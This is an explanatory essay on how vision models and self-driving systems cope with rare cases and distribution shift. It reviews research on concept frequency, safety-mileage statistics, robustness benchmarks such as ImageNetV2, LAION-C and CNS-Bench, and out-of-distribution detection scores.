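A search tool might find rare images in a large archive without 7,000 hours of labour. Embacher and colleagues tested this with text queries and models that had not been trained on their labels. The best model had a mean average precision of 14.27%. Ranking the images at random would score far below 1% for the rarest classes, so the tool helps, but most of the work remains. Searches for medical staff returned ambulances, and searches for fog returned dirty windscreens. Small objects were much harder to find. Another model, BLIP2, scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. Fine-tuning it on the new labels raised its overall score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

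### Rare concepts in web-scale training sets

Rare cases might remain because a driving company's archive is too narrow. Datasets of hundreds of millions of captioned web images cover far more kinds of things, and people often describe the performance of models trained on them as "zero-shot" when the models have had no labelled examples of the task. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined how much of that performance depends on how often the tested concepts appeared in training, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*.

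"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets and counted the images containing each one in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million images. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagging program found it in the picture. The paper then compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and the rest generated images from text.

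For the CLIP models, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training images with the concept)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds b percentage points of accuracy. If b were 10, going from 100 images of a concept to 1,000 would add 10 points, and so would going from 100,000 to 1 million.

Near-copies of test images in the training set do not seem to fully explain why models do better on frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million. Performance fell, but the relation between frequency and accuracy remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

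Concepts appear on the web at very uneven rates. More than two-thirds of the concepts studied were almost absent from the training sets relative to the sets' size. The sets also lacked many of the same concepts, with correlations in concept frequency between 0.63 and 0.97, so merging several web collections does little to fill the gaps.

The "Let It Wag!" dataset tests the tail directly with 130,000 hand-checked images of the 290 least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, the standard test of everyday object classes, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for more capable models. Among the largest models, each additional point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts.

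This is strong evidence that frequency predicts accuracy, but somewhat weaker evidence about the effect of adding data, because the comparison is between different concepts and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, would be difficult to tell from other small brown snakes with any number of pictures. The "exponential" in the title also applies mainly to untargeted collection. Enlarging a whole web crawl tenfold means collecting ten times as much of everything, but a developer who can find 900 more pictures of a concept that has 100 gets the same tenfold increase for that concept. The hard part is then knowing which concept to look for and finding pictures of it.

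Newer results on road scenes are consistent with this. Embacher and colleagues (2026) found that their more frequent classes were generally easier to retrieve, although average precision tends to favour common classes anyway. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 dataset of road works on which strong foundation models did poorly until developers adapted them to such scenes.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

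Demonstrating safety also takes many miles of driving when failures are rare. If a car fails at a rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − λ)^n, or about e^(−λn). After n miles without a failure, a rate λ can be rejected at the usual 5% level if e^(−λn) is below 0.05, which happens when λn exceeds about 3.0. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

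Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need them to drive 3.0 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

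A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That conclusion depends partly on fleet size, since 5,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in three months. It also depends on which outcome is measured, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and a few million miles can provide some evidence about their rate. The calculation assumes that all miles are equivalent, but miles driven before a major software update or a move to a snowy city are weaker evidence of safety afterward.

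*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates from RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye for using a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the binomial distribution. They used the normal approximation for the 8.8 billion figure, where they expected 96 deaths.

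Another objection is that engineers already know something about a car's safety before they road-test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, argues for asking how much the test miles add to their prior confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that their car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. Then 36 million miles without a death would raise their confidence from 90% to 95%. Starting from 90% reduces the testing needed only if they had good grounds for that figure, and such grounds tend to leave out unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

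### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, described a limit on the "drive, fail, fix" approach in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). His 2018 slides compared two hypothetical worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer drives a billion test miles and fixes whatever goes wrong.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
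|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Times each kind occurs in the test | about 10 | 0.01 on average |
| Share of kinds seen | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | potentially unlimited | 1.01 million |

The same development work might remove every surprise if there are 100 kinds of surprise, but it removes only about 1% of them if there are 100,000. The rule of three does not help here because it bounds the rate of each kind separately. After a billion miles, any one unseen kind probably occurs no more than three times per billion miles, but 99,000 such kinds together still cause almost a thousand surprises over that distance.

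The developer can find out which case applies from the test results. With 100 kinds, almost none would appear exactly once during the test, so the Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be 99%. The slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and a count from a real fleet would be strong evidence on whether the tail is heavy.

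Koopman adds in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a case can be new even if everything in it is familiar. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If a construction worker holds a similar pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The 90 classes in *SearchAD* form 4,005 pairs and 117,480 groups of three, without counting differences in where the objects are or what they are doing. These numbers overstate the problem because most combinations call for no special behaviour, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

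Koopman thinks the industry probably won't solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future, but his definition of an edge case makes that conclusion too easy to reach. He counts any mistake by a car without an equipment defect as an edge case, reasoning that the car must have been under-trained for it. But models also make mistakes on ordinary inputs that resemble their training data, as when a pedestrian's score falls just below the detection threshold, and some of those mistakes have little to do with rarity.

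In 2024, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng called a related difficulty the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so infrequent that most driving data carries almost no information about them, which makes learning as well as testing difficult. If one example in a million shows such an event and training processes 1,000 examples at a time, 999 batches in 1,000 contain none. Measuring the model's error on these events to within about 10% takes at least 100 of them, and finding that many takes about 100 million examples. The events also differ in speed, position, weather and the behaviour of other people, so even 100 cover only a few of the possibilities.

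### Handling a case without having seen it

A model often doesn't need to learn each kind of case separately, although these arguments assume it does. A car should avoid a sofa, a mattress and a fallen wardrobe alike, so what the model learns from one may carry over to the others. In Beery and colleagues' study of wildlife cameras, detectors found animals at new sites almost as well as at familiar ones, even though identifying the species was much harder. If engineers group cases by the response they require rather than by object, the tail may be far lighter. This approach fails when two scenes look alike but require different responses, as in Koopman's stop-sign pole example.

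Tests on rare driving scenes modestly support the idea that general knowledge helps. Tang and colleagues had a large vision-language model describe the hazards in Waymo's long-tail scenes and suggest how to respond. A smaller planning model that received these descriptions chose better paths than recent alternatives. The large model wrote its descriptions in advance, so the experiment did not test whether it could produce them fast enough to use while driving.

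Xu and colleagues scored a simple planner built on Gemini by how closely its paths matched ones that human raters preferred. The planner scored 7.14 out of 10 on long-tail scenes, and 7.22 after fine-tuning on their new dataset. The gain may be small because Gemini's earlier training already covered most of what the new examples contained, or because some 2,000 training scenes were too few to make much difference. The score measures the chosen path, so it can't separate better perception from better planning.

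Engineers can use simulation to generate more examples of rare hazards. If a hazard occurs in one drive in a million, collecting 100 examples would take about 100 million real drives. If engineers make it appear in one simulated drive in ten, they need only about 1,000. They can still estimate the real failure rate by giving each simulated hazard an importance weight of 0.00001. Tang and colleagues cite two generative models, GAIA-1 and DriveDreamer-2, that can produce rare hazards on request for training and stress tests.

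The saving applies only to hazards that someone has thought of or that the generator can produce. An event that never appears in simulation gets no weight. The true frequency of each event also has to be estimated, and for very rare events the estimate may be a guess. A simulated image can also differ from a real one in ways that matter to the model, as with the roadside detector that learned a game engine's texture.

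A car can also respond safely to an object it can't identify. If lidar detects something solid in the lane, the car can slow down or stop. Driverless-car companies also let the car contact a remote human assistant. If every unusual mile in Waymo's count led to one call, 1,000 cars travelling at 25 miles per hour would make about eight calls an hour, which a small staff could answer.

Koopman considers remote assistance essential, but lists several ways it can fail. The car has to detect that it needs help, and machine-learning models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The assistant needs enough information to understand the scene, and enough time and control over the car to resolve the problem. Assistants also make mistakes that the car cannot catch. If an assistant misreports the colour of a traffic light, the car may drive through a red one. An average of eight calls an hour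 is a poor guide to demand during a power cut, when hundreds of cars may need help at once.

A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag on a freeway puts the drivers behind it at risk, so the system still has to distinguish harmless oddities from dangerous ones. The fallback of slowing down or calling for help also works only if the system detects the hazard, which it fails to do if it mistakes a flooded road for wet asphalt.

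## Whether larger training sets close the gap

Even if no dataset can cover every rare case, a model trained on more data might cope better with conditions that its training set lacks. More data could raise accuracy in new conditions, narrow the gap in accuracy between familiar conditions and new ones, or close that gap completely. People often treat evidence for one of these outcomes as evidence for another.

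An invented example shows how these come apart. A developer trains a detector on growing amounts of driving logs from a few cities, then counts the objects it misses per 1,000, both in those cities and in a new one:

| Training logs | Misses in familiar cities | Misses in new city | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 hours | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 hours | 10 | 35 | 25 | 3.5 |
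| 1,000,000 hours | 5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 5.5 |

The misses in the new city follow 20 + 60 × (1/2)^k, where k is the number of tenfold increases since the first row. Each increase lowers the misses and narrows the gap, but the gap never falls below 20 because more logs from the old cities don't contain whatever is different about the new one. The ratio of misses in the new city to misses in the old cities grows, so the developer's own test results become a worse guide to the new city as the detector improves.

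Researchers have mostly studied this question with image classifiers, because they can train thousands of them and test them all on the same pictures.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers spent most of a decade competing on its test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures uploaded to the same site, Flickr, in a similar period, then paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

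Models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new test set built to replicate the original ImageNet one. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance can't explain a drop this large, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, on which researchers had compared and tuned their models for years. In that case, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more:

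new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. When they used only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models' scores returned almost exactly to the old level. A small difference in how people selected the photographs had lowered the scores by more than ten points.

By this formula the gap is 20.2 − 0.11 × old accuracy, or 12.5 points for a model that scores 70% on the old test and 11.4 points for one that scores 80%, so it narrows slowly as models improve. But the best model's error rate rose by a larger factor than AlexNet's. AlexNet's went from 43.5% to 56.0%, a factor of 1.3, while the best model's went from 17.1% to 27.8%, a factor of 1.6. On CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, the best model lost only three points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled,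 from 1.6% to 4.5%. Someone who relies on a published error rate would care more about the factor than about the points.

### Larger and more realistic shifts

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to depart from the ImageNet distribution, which ImageNetV2 had tried to reproduce. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned instructions for the background, the object's rotation and the camera's position. This made cues such as a chair's upright position or a nearby table unreliable. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On those shared classes, well-known models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. The newer models did better on both tests, but the gap remained large.

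*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose distribution shifts arise in real applications. They include 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, tissue slides from five hospitals, and satellite images from different regions and years. One model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of the satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Across the ten datasets, models did substantially worse outside their training distribution, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap.

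Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a substantial drop in performance. WILDS is therefore good evidence that large gaps exist and are hard to remove, but it can't show how common they are.

### Accuracy on the line

The formula for ImageNetV2 is one case of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. They first replaced each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction a of the area under the curve to its left. This stretches the ends of the scale, so 98% and 99% are farther apart on the plot than 50% and 51%.

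On many shifts the models then fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images. Old methods, such as finding the most similar training image and copying its label, lay on the same line as modern neural networks.

Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training images. More data from the same source raised accuracy under shift, but only by about as much as the improvement on the ordinary test predicted.

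The line is an observed regularity that theory does not require, and it has exceptions. The bound by Ben-David and colleagues allows a model's accuracy in a new setting to fall anywhere within a wide range. On the tissue slides, models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, equivalent to guessing, to 95% at a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but heavy random alteration of the training images reduced it.

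Wildlife cameras were another partial exception. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line relating familiar to shifted accuracy than models trained only on camera images, and the second group's line fitted poorly, accounting for 54% of the variation. Training on a different kind of data can therefore change this relation, which more of the same data did not do.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

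Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a way to measure such a change. Let β(x) be the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts for a model whose ordinary accuracy is x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on shifted data − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Here are three invented models, with β taken from the ImageNetV2 formula:

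| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 57.5% | 12.5 | 57.5% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 68.6% | 11.4 | 68.6% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 62.0% | 8.0 | 57.5% | +4.5 |

B improves on A in the usual way, by being more accurate on both tests. C has the smallest gap and the only positive effective robustness, but B is the better choice for someone who needs a classifier today because it is more accurate than C on both tests. Effective robustness matters to researchers because it may reveal a method that would also help stronger models.

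Effective robustness can mislead if used alone. Some models were trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool them. They averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on consecutive video frames, but they were less accurate on the hardest frames than comparable ordinary models, by 8.5 points on average for one network design.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. These included ObjectNet, where they note that accuracy still drops substantially after allowing for questionable labels. Most techniques for improving robustness helped little on unmodified photographs, though many had done well on altered images such as those in ImageNet-C. This 2019 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet's test pictures at five strengths. Effective robustness to such corruptions had a correlation of only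 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but their benefit was inconsistent. Models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNetV2. Of two models trained on a 300-million-image Google dataset, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness. As of 2020, extra data had narrowed the gap a little, and only when it came from a new source.

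### CLIP's gain and the dispute over its cause

The first large gain came a year later with OpenAI's image-text model CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images. It can classify ImageNet images zero-shot by choosing the class name that best fits each one. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reports that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven naturally shifted test sets by up to 75%.

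One of the smaller versions scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The formula predicts about 50.2% on ImageNetV2, so the model's effective robustness is nearly 6 points, roughly four times that of the Instagram models. The model is still less accurate on both tests than the best ImageNet-trained models of 2018.

This comparison has a weakness because ImageNet is the familiar distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which was trained on web data. If the web contains plenty of both photographs and sketches, neither is new to CLIP, and a small gap between them is no evidence that it can handle anything new.

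Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined several possible causes and attributed the gain to the distribution of the training data rather than to its size or to learning from language. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that captions also contribute. It is still unclear from either paper which property of the data matters. It could be general variety, or the web may happen to contain images much like the test images.

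Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by removing those images. They started with about 200 million captioned web images from LAION-400M, a public collection, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every web image that was more similar than that, so the remaining web data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. They then retrained CLIP from scratch.

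For a test set of black-and-white sketches, this meant deleting 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP kept most of its advantage. For a broader set of renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. On ObjectNet, accuracy hardly changed, from 44.0% to 43.7%.

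A year later some of the same researchers reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed a whole visual style instead of individual images. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the other 200 million. With strict thresholds, the classifiers picked out 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The team then trained CLIP models on sets of equal size and tested them on images that they had sorted in the same way:

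| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would have made up for it.

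The two results are compatible because the 2023 study left most of the renditions in place. By the later count, at least 6.4% of that study's most heavily pruned training set, or around 11 million images, were renditions. For a test sketch of a dog, the first method removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. The model could still learn from the photographs what dogs look like, and from the other sketches how a drawing simplifies an animal. The second method removed the sketches of cats too.

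On this reading, CLIP needs training examples of the kind of change it will meet, but not near-copies of the test images. Similarly, its accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. The 2023 study raised the idea that CLIP combines objects and styles in this way but left the question open. The later results are consistent with that idea but don't test it object by object.

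Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training only creates an illusion of generalisation. Their conclusion fits the results on renditions better than the results on photographs. The model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of deliberately difficult photographs as models trained on the full mixture. Overlap in style can't explain that part of CLIP's gain, which may come from the greater variety of viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting in web photographs.

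### LAION-C, a test with distortions the web lacks

Tests made from sketches and blurred photographs do not measure how a model handles unfamiliar images if it saw similar images in training. This is a particular problem for ImageNet-C, on which recent models score well. Its noise, blur and compression artefacts were new to models trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but they are common on the web.

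Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur online:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, stars and squares.
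- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths, from mild to nearly impossible, to 273 images in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. This gives about 131,000 test images. Three checks support the claim that these images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's. A search of the web images for ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Models did worse on LAION-C, which is weak evidence because a test can be hard for other reasons. LAION-C was also further from the web images on a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, at about 70 against 40 for ImageNet-C.

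The team tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models that accept both images and text. For comparison, 19 students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory and earned a bonus for high scores. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Guessing would score about 6%.

To find out whether the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, the researchers also fine-tuned one large model on more than 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" means the best of the 18 for which Li and colleagues list scores by distortion:

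| Distortion | Best person | Best model | One model before fine-tuning | Same model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

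The best models roughly matched the best-scoring people on the first three distortions and were far ahead on the other three. Averaged over all six, the strongest model scored 67.5%, the best people 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had outperformed models by a wide margin on distorted images. These results are some of the best evidence that broad training helps with conditions absent from the training data.

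A model can outperform people on distorted pictures without closing the gap, because people have trouble with those pictures too. The fine-tuned model scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures of the same 16 classes and about 57% on the distorted ones, a loss of more than 40 points. Only the luminance checkerboard caused almost no loss, and only for the strongest models.

Fine-tuning raised that model's average from about 57% to 88% and barely affected its score on undistorted pictures, which went from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for the task. The model had already trained on about two billion web images, and a few hundred thousand distorted ones added some 30 points, as one would expect if the remaining errors come mostly from missing coverage rather than too little data overall. But the experiment tested only the distortions used in fine-tuning,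 so it can't show whether the model would have improved on a seventh type.

Some of the comparisons with people also favour the models, because the best person and best model were picked separately for each distortion, from many more models than people. Each participant saw two of the distortions, so only about six people attempted each one. Full-strength stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think models probably succeed there by using the background. That strategy is risky on a road, though sensible on this test. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures.

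Sixteen broad classes are much easier than the thousand in ImageNet, and mosaics of unrelated photographs don't occur in driving. A good average can also hide a specific failure. BEiT-v2-L, which scores 87.4% on ImageNet, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes, not far above chance.

### Larger models and gradual changes

Developers usually enlarge the model along with the training set, so some of the benefit of scale might come from the model's size. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *CNS-Bench*. They used an image generator to apply 14 changes to pictures of 100 ImageNet classes: eight artistic styles and six weather or dust effects. Small add-ons to the generator let them strengthen each change gradually, for example from a dusting of snow to an object almost buried in it. An automatic filter removed pictures in which the object had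 been lost, leaving 192,168 images.

Dünkel and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost as a fraction of what AlexNet lost, so lower is better. Within one family of networks trained on the same data, the score improved from 0.747 for the small version to 0.574 for the large one, then worsened slightly to 0.582 for the largest. But the larger versions were also more accurate in general, and once the researchers accounted for that, additional parameters brought no further benefit. The remaining correlation between size and accuracy under shift was significantly negative, at −0.36 for this family. Larger models did better under shift because they were more accurate in general, and the same was true of models trained on more data from the same source.

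When the researchers compared versions of a single network design, a better training method helped more than a much larger labelled dataset. Ordinary labelled training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes gave a score of 0.926, where lower is better. Adding the full ImageNet collection of more than 21,000 classes improved the score to 0.722. A version that first learned from the 1,000-class set without labels, and then trained on the labels, reached 0.636.

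Models trained on web data lost the least accuracy. Under the strongest changes, a large CLIP model fell from 87% to 82%, while ResNet-50 fell from 91% to 72%. The gap nearly closed for CLIP on these changes, but the test may understate its losses. The automatic filter used a CLIP model to decide whether an object was still recognisable, which could have removed some of the pictures that are hardest for CLIP.

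Testing at only one strength of distribution shift can rank models incorrectly. One model outperformed the others on lightly painted pictures but did worse than them on heavily painted ones. In snow, failures accumulated gradually, but in the cartoon style most appeared at about the same strength. An engineer who tests a camera only in light snow could miss the point where it stops working.

Generated images can fill gaps in coverage as well as reveal them. The team fine-tuned ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ordinary images. Its accuracy on a separate set of real paintings, sculptures and other renditions rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. Unlike the LAION-C experiment, this one tested whether the added examples helped with images from another source.

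### From photographs to driving

When choosing shifts for WILDS, Koh and colleagues considered object recognition in driving scenes from new locations, using the BDD100K dataset. They left it out because the change of location caused no appreciable loss in performance, probably because cars and pedestrians look similar from place to place. The result covers only recognition of common objects, so it is weak evidence about rare hazards or about whether planning software will choose a safe path through an unfamiliar junction.

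In the experiment with renditions, CLIP models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. If driving works the same way, a company with a large archive of driving in sunny cities would need to record less driving in snow to expand to a snowy city, but it would still need some. The archive might help more than the photographs did, since a snowy street resembles a sunny one more than a sketch resembles a photograph.

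The company can find out by running the test in the opening example on its own logs. It would hold out one city, train on growing shares of the data from the others, and plot the miss rate in the held-out city. If the curve is still falling steeply, more driving in the familiar cities will help. If it has levelled off well above the miss rate in those cities, the company should record next in the new conditions.

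## Detecting inputs and changes the model was not trained for

Before release, a company can label images from a new city and count the objects the model misses, but after release, images arrive faster than anyone can label them. Engineers therefore look for signs that the model may be failing, both in the images and in the model's outputs. They may want to know whether one image is unlike the training data, whether the stream of images has changed, or how accurate the model is now. People often confuse these tasks, and a method that works for one can be useless for another.

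| Task | What goes in | Computation | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an unfamiliar input | One image | A score for how unusual the image looks to the model | Accept or flag | Unfamiliar objects that share features with known classes |
| Notice a changed stream | Two batches of images, or a run of right and wrong answers | The difference between older and newer data | Alarm or no alarm | Harmless changes can be large and costly ones small |
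| Estimate accuracy without labels | Labelled held-out images and unlabelled new ones | A link between confidence and accuracy, fitted on the held-out images | An estimated accuracy | Confident mistakes |

### Scoring a single image

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f_i(x) into positive numbers that add up to 1:

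p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The simplest detector flags an image if the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, is below a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), but warned that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Suppose a wildlife classifier gives one image logits of 9, 2 and 1 for deer, fox and badger, and gives another 5, −2 and −3. The maximum softmax probability is 99.9% for both. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the level by using an energy score instead:

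E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The negative energy, −E(x), is about 9 for the first image and 5 for the second, so a threshold of 7 flags only the second. In a real pair from the paper, a familiar photograph had a softmax score of 1.00 and an image from an unfamiliar dataset had 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

Other detectors measure distance. They take the features z that the network computes just before its logits, and find how far these lie from the nearest class. The Mahalanobis score is

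d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features for class c in training, and the matrix Σ describes how features usually vary around those averages. A deviation counts for more in a direction where training images vary little.

Engineers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, so the detector wrongly flags the other 5%. Researchers then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. With a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues cut that share from 51% using the softmax score to 33% using the energy score, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets.

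### Why a model can be confident about unfamiliar images

Softmax compares the known classes with one another and has no class for "something else". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can assign one of its classes high confidence even though the airplane resembles neither animal.

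Distance scores can fail because training rewards a network only for features that separate the classes it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger models learn more of the useful features, but slowly. They also learn many that don't help, and the best features for detecting one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

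Networks can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs because of their geometry. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and make the network piecewise linear. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number t, the network eventually stays on one linear piece, where each logit is a_i·t + b_i. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no constant terms, confidence is 88% at t = 10 and 99.995% at t = 50. Energy does not help here, because the largest logit grows too.

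The result implies that ordinary training does not make confidence fall with distance from the training data. It doesn't imply that every strange photograph gets a confident answer, because pixel values have an upper limit and a photograph can't move arbitrarily far along such a line. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that provably dominates the original ones far from the training data.

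A model can be trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs as "other", but this works only as well as the examples of "other" it is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice.

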